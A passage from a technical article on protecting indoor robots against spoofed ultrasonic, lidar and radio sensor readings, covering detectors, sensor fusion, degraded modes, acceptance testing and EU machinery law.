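Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated this on magnetic speed sensors and radio tag readers, and they expect it to work for ultrasound too. Lou and colleagues disagree, because an ultrasonic transmitter keeps ringing after it is switched off. That is a good argument against very short silences, but a weaker one against skipping a whole pulse, since the ringing from the previous pulse has died away by then. Skipping a pulse would lose one reading and expose an attacker who transmits without listening for the sensor's pulses. It might miss an attacker who waits for each pulse before answering. It might also miss the steady tone, if that false echo arises only after the sensor transmits.

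The method also assumes that nobody has altered the object being measured. Foam around a post or a mirror beside a corridor is enough to violate this assumption, although Shoukry and colleagues consider such alterations impractical for ultrasound and radar.

### Checks on the received signal

When the pulses come at random times, false distances jump about while true ones mostly change smoothly. SoundFence, the defence that Lou and colleagues built, counts these jumps. No single setting worked for every attack, so they propose running several detectors side by side:

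| Attacker's pulses | Condition for an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms, as a share of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | More than 15 of the last 20 changes exceed 10 cm | 96.7% | 0.12% |
| Medium | More than 8 of the last 13 exceed 80 cm | 97.3% | 0% |
| Slow | More than 2 of the last 7 exceed 2.5 m | 95.3% | 3.3% |

Lou and colleagues summarize this as detecting more than 95% of abnormal readings, but the experiment counted attacks of about five seconds each. The score did not depend on how quickly the alarm came. At about five readings a second, 16 large changes take at least 3.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.6 m. The detector for slow pulses needs only three changes, or 0.6 seconds.

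The false alarms are also more frequent than they look as percentages. At five readings a second, 0.12% is about one every three minutes, and 3.3% is one every six seconds. Lou and colleagues picked the settings that worked best on the data they had collected, so the results would probably be worse in a new room. The detectors also work only while the measured distance keeps jumping. If tape or foam hides the echo, the reading settles at its maximum and the detectors don't raise an alarm.

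SoundFence's other check uses the weaker echoes from other surfaces that usually follow both a true echo and a false pulse. It divides the power of these later echoes by the power of the first sound and treats a low ratio as a sign of an attack, because a false pulse comes straight from a transmitter and is louder than a true echo. With the best settings, the check separated all 50 false pulses from all 50 true echoes at distances of 0.3 to 1.5 m. One other setting missed 20% of the false pulses, and another rejected 14% of the true echoes.

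The researchers recorded these sounds with a separate microphone and stayed away from walls, which added unwanted echoes. A wall-following robot has to stay near walls, so it would need its own tests. Lou and colleagues also acknowledge that extremely rapid false pulses might get past both checks.

An ultrasonic sensor might also recognize its own sound, but this isn't yet a protection that a robot could use. Cheek, Khuttan and colleagues, in *Physical Fingerprinting of Ultrasonic Sensors and Applications to Sensor Security*, recorded five sensors of the same model in a foam-lined box and found that small manufacturing differences gave each a slightly different spectrum. They trained a classifier to tell the five apart. But they recorded the pulses directly rather than as echoes from objects, and they did not implement the step that would reject a sound from an unknown transmitter. The most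 useful feature, the position of the spectrum's peak, also worked poorly when the distance varied.

Attackers can also disturb a sensor's electronics with radio waves. *SecureTrack* (Singh, 2025) tested this on ultrasonic and engine sensors and found that a vehicle's built-in diagnostics could not detect the interference. The SecureTrack system measures the interference with a small antenna and sends an alert. It can't detect false echoes made with sound, and an alert alone doesn't restore the robot's correct distance reading.

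### Comparing readings with movement

A robot can check its range readings against its wheel and motion sensors, which false sound or light doesn't affect. At 0.5 m/s and nine readings a second, the distance to a wall ahead should shrink by about 5.6 cm per reading. A jump from 60 cm to 5 m between readings would mean the wall was moving away at about 40 m/s. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of plausibility check in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*. After such a jump, the robot can keep the old obstacle in memory until a different sensor confirms that the way is clear. This will sometimes delay the robot unnecessarily, for instance when a door opens.

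A gradual error, such as RoboFuzz's steadily rising distances or a slowly changing tone, can pass the check. Higgins and colleagues add that an attacker who understands how the measurements relate can choose false values that agree with each other, though this usually requires falsifying several sensors at once.

For lidar localization, the defence that Nagata and colleagues proposed against their own laser attack is called ISD-SLAM. It calculates

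D = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂

where E₁ is the disagreement in direction between the lidar estimate and the motion sensors, E₂ is the disagreement in speed, and the weights add up to 1. The program switches to the motion sensors when *D* exceeds a threshold, and after the attack it joins the new lidar estimate to the earlier path. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors.

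In a hospital, a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct, because attacks there are rare. If half of the moments in the test were under attack, the program raised a false alarm in about 4% of normal moments. At that rate, if only one moment in a thousand is under attack, about 98% of the alarms will be false. The designer can raise the threshold, but the program will then miss more slow drifts. A drift of 2 cm a second uses up 70 cm of clearance in 35 seconds. Nagata and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation, and they say the weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

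### Interval fusion

If several sensors measure the same distance, the robot can look for values that most of them agree on. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee use a method in which each sensor gives an interval instead of a single number. The interval is wide enough to contain the true distance whenever the sensor works within its specification. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors give false readings, the method finds every point that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals. The result is the interval from the smallest of these points to the largest.

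Suppose three sensors face a wall 0.6 m away and report [0.55, 0.65], [0.58, 0.62] and [1.9, 2.1] m. If at most one sensor is false, the result must lie in at least two of these intervals. Moving up from zero, the number of overlapping intervals rises to one at 0.55 m and two at 0.58 m, then falls to one at 0.62 m and zero at 0.65 m. Between 1.9 and 2.1 m it is only one. The result is therefore [0.58, 0.62] m, and the false reading has no effect.

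A more careful attacker would choose a false interval that overlaps a true one. If the third sensor reports [0.64, 0.84], the points from 0.64 to 0.65 also lie in two intervals, and the result widens to [0.58, 0.65]. The widened interval still contains the true distance, which is guaranteed if only one sensor gives a false reading. A robot that acts on the lower end, 0.58 m, is as safe as before.

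Ivanov and colleagues show that with three sensors, one of them false, the result can be no wider than the widest interval, which may be the false one. With four sensors, one of them false, it can be no wider than some true interval. They also show that past readings can narrow the result but never widen it. For example, if the previous result was [0.63, 0.68] and the wheels show that the robot has since moved 5 to 6 cm closer to the wall, the wall must now be between 0.57 and 0.63 m away. This narrows the current result from [0.58, 0.65] to [0.58, 0.63].

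The method fails if two sensors give false readings that agree. If the correct sensor reports [0.55, 0.65] and the other two report [1.9, 2.1] and [1.95, 2.05], the result is [1.95, 2.05]. This interval looks reliable because it is narrow, but it is wrong by 1.4 m. If the two false intervals did not overlap, no point would lie in two intervals and the robot could detect a problem. The designer could set *f* to 2, which gives [0.55, 2.1]. A robot that acts on the lower end would then stop in time, but a falsely short reading from any one sensor would also stop it.

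Other fusion methods also require fewer than half of the sensors to be false. The 2021 version of *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes one based on how well the sensors in each group agree with the group's average.

Sensors of the same type can easily break this condition, because one attack, such as the steady tone, may affect them all. If three identical ultrasonic sensors face a jamming source, all three may report 5 m, and the fusion method will treat their agreement as strong evidence. Sensors of the same type can also share accidental errors. Two lidars facing a glass door may both measure the wall behind it and outvote the one ultrasonic sensor that detects the glass.

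It is therefore better to combine sensors that work in different ways, such as an ultrasonic sensor, a lidar and a depth camera. The sensors have to cover the same space, so the robot should compare the ultrasonic reading with the shortest lidar distance within the ultrasonic sensor's cone. The 24 sensors on the SCITOS G5 wall follower face in different directions, so the robot can't compare their readings to settle on one distance.

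Researchers know less about attackers who falsify several kinds of sensor at once. Vanderbilt University's *Survey of navigational perception sensors security in autonomous vehicles* (2025) identifies this as a research gap, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the fragility of combined sensing among the field's overlooked problems.

### Controllers that tolerate a false reading

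Designers can also build a controller so that one false reading has little effect on its decision. Suppose five sensors at the front of a robot all measure the same wall. If the controller uses the smallest of the five distances, up to four sensors can read too long without changing the result, but a single sensor that reads too short will change it. If the controller uses the third smallest, it tolerates two errors in either direction, but it ignores a table leg that only one or two sensors detect. For a robot that can stop safely, the smallest reading is usually the better choice.

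A neural network's design offers no such guarantee, and adversarial training mostly prepares it for small errors. The designer can instead train the network with individual readings replaced by the maximum distance, then use a verifier to check that no single false reading leads to a dangerous command. The robot will still need another protection for when every sensor facing the obstacle is wrong.

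### Slowing down and stopping independently

A slower robot gives its detectors more time. For the example robot, the table shows how long the distance ahead can be false before the robot can no longer stop short of the wall:

| Speed | Time available to detect the error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 0.2 m/s | 2.6 s |
| 0.1 m/s | 5.6 s |

SoundFence's random pulse timing shortens each of these times by about 0.2 seconds. Its detector for fast pulses needs at least 3.2 seconds, so it would be quick enough only at around 0.1 m/s. The speed limit should depend on the place or on a separate sensor, not on a distance that the attacker can falsify.

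An independent protective stop can cover cases the detectors miss, especially if its sensor works on a different principle from those that steer the robot. For a robot steered by ultrasound, that sensor could be a laser scanner made for safety use. An attacker would then have to falsify the ultrasound and laser readings at once.

A contact bumper is even harder to deceive from a distance, but it reacts only when the robot touches something. If the bumper can be pushed in by 3 cm, and the robot starts braking 0.05 seconds after contact at 1 m/s², its speed determines whether the bumper is enough. At 0.2 m/s the robot travels 1 cm before braking and 2 cm while braking, so it stops just as the bumper is fully pushed in. At 0.5 m/s it needs 15 cm to stop, so its rigid body hits the obstacle. A bumper also can't detect a staircase, so the robot needs a sensor that points at the floor.

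### When detection stops the robot

Gluck and colleagues object that detection can turn a deception attack into a denial of service, because the robot loses its ultrasonic sensor if it stops using it whenever it detects strong noise. An attacker who only wants to stop deliveries can then do so by setting off the alarm, without having to fake a believable distance.

Detection alone doesn't keep the robot working, but an attacker can already stop most robots with one falsely short distance reading, or by standing in front of them. Detection takes away the more dangerous option of making the robot drive into something. For an indoor robot, accepting some stops to avoid collisions is usually worthwhile, provided that false alarms are rare. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) addresses the related problem of telling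 attacks from brief sensor faults, so that a system doesn't treat every fault as an attack.

A degraded mode, in which the robot keeps working with fewer abilities, addresses much of the objection. After an alarm, the example robot could ignore its ultrasonic sensors, slow to 0.2 m/s, and continue with its laser scanner and bumper. A 50 m corridor would then take just over four minutes instead of 100 seconds. If the robot instead loses its lidar position, it can rely on its motion sensors for a while, as ISD-SLAM does. If their estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled and the robot has 70 cm of clearance on each side, it could reach a wall after 35 m, so it should stop well before then and call an operator.

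The best response also depends on where the robot is. A robot halfway across a road should finish crossing if its remaining sensors show that the way is clear, while one beside a staircase should stop at once. The designer has to choose the response for every part of the route beforehand. The robot also needs a rule for returning to normal operation, such as requiring a minute without alarms and a successful check against a known wall. Otherwise an attacker who transmits in short bursts could make it switch repeatedly between modes.

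If an attacker disables every sensor that measures the space ahead, the robot cannot keep moving safely, even in a degraded mode. It must stop, and someone must find the cause.

### Acceptance testing

A protection that works on its own may fail on the robot, for example if its alarm arrives too late or another program ignores it. Test results also don't carry over well from one system to another. Gahm, Haller and Kriesten (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors*, found that physical changes to the surroundings weakened the signal but did not fully hide objects from their system, whereas tape and foam hid objects completely in earlier tests on another sensor. They also falsified or blocked data on the link between the sensor and the control unit with moderate effort, so tests should cover that link as well as the signals travelling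 through the air. Their procedure is a good model because they listed the threats, estimated the risk of each, tested the estimates in the laboratory, and corrected them.

Testing can begin with recorded data. The tester replaces some readings with false ones to check whether the alarm goes off, and runs long recordings of normal driving to count false alarms. These tests take few resources, but they can't show what happens after a wrong command, so the tester also needs a closed-loop simulation. The simulation allows thousands of collisions without damage, though its echoes and brakes may be unrealistic.

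The last stage is a trial of the whole robot. The testers should use their own robot, with the site owner's permission, in a closed area with soft obstacles and nobody in the robot's path. One person should hold an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the robot's software. For most tests, the testers can falsify the readings in software, as RoboFuzz did, which avoids disturbing other people's devices. A few tests should use real sensor covers and sound-absorbing obstacles, because falsifying readings in software doesn't test the sensor itself.

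The tester should set the pass criteria before the trials begin. For the example robot they could be:

| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Contact | None in any run |
| Minimum clearance | At least 10 cm in every run |
| Detection delay | At most 0.43 s at 0.5 m/s, or 1.2 s at 0.3 m/s |
| False alarms | Fewer than one per eight-hour shift |

The required clearance determines the limits on delay, which apply to the slowest detection, not the average. The false-alarm criterion is strict because, at five readings a second, SoundFence's rate of 0.12% would produce about 170 false alarms in a shift.

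The trials should include runs without an attack, runs with the protections switched off, and runs that begin in the degraded mode. The tester needs the unprotected runs to tell whether a protection worked or the attack was too weak. The tester has to repeat the trials after any change to the network or the sensors.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the robot passes every one of *n* independent runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

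p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 10% after 30 successful runs, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. If each run takes two minutes, 3,000 runs take 100 hours. The same rule applies to time, so three shifts without a false alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the average is below one per shift.

The runs have to be independent. A tester who repeats one recording 300 times with small changes learns little more than from running it once. The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions tested. If the 300 runs cover ten floor surfaces with 30 runs each, the failure rate on any one surface could still be almost 10%.

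It doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. Suppose the robot always fails when the attacker stands in one spot, and a tester who picks positions at random chooses that spot once in 200 runs on average. The robot still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 runs, but an attacker who finds the spot will succeed every time. Some of the testers should therefore act as the attacker, with full knowledge of the protections and time to search for the worst case. The others can then repeat the worst attacks found. A report that states how long the search lasted and what the testers were allowed to change is more useful than a failure rate alone.

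### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes protection against attack part of machine safety law. It applies from 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*), so the older Machinery Directive is still in force in early December 2026. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers get no transition period in which they can choose between the two. A correction listed by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, moved the date from 14 to 20 January, but some announcements give the wrong day. The Cypriot labour inspectorate was still giving the 14th in October (Cyprus News Agency, 2026, *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*).

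Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* summarizes Section 1.1.9 as requiring that connecting another device to a machine does not create a hazard, and that nobody can tamper with the machine's control software. Product Compliance Institute's *EU Machinery Regulation Compliance* quotes a second duty, which is to protect control systems against "malicious attempts from third parties". A false echo doesn't fit the first duty well, because the attacker connects nothing and changes no software. It fits the second much better, because it is a deliberate attempt to make the control system act dangerously.

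How a manufacturer should prove compliance is less clear. A European standard on protection against corruption, prEN 50742, is meant to help, but *Updated joint industry position on cybersecurity provisions*, published in February 2026, said the standards were very general and not expected before late 2026. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for the security rules to be postponed. According to IBF Solutions, industry proposed 11 December 2027 as the date for section 1.1.9 and part of section 1.2.1, on control systems. Unless lawmakers agree to this, manufacturers have to plan for January 2027.

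The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, becomes fully applicable on that later date. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026. It will help against an attacker who changes a robot's software or its sensor data on a network. It is less certain to help against false sound or light, because a fully updated robot can still accept a false echo.

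The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, also removed machinery and its AI safety components from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems, according to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague and keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Robot makers can already keep such a record by logging raw readings, alarms and commands.

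Robot standards give little help in choosing these protections. The cybersecurity clause in ISO 10218 doesn't address false echoes, and the standard doesn't cover service robots that deal with the public. The maker of a hospital delivery cart therefore has to justify its protections under the Machinery Regulation's general duties, and can use the acceptance tests as evidence.
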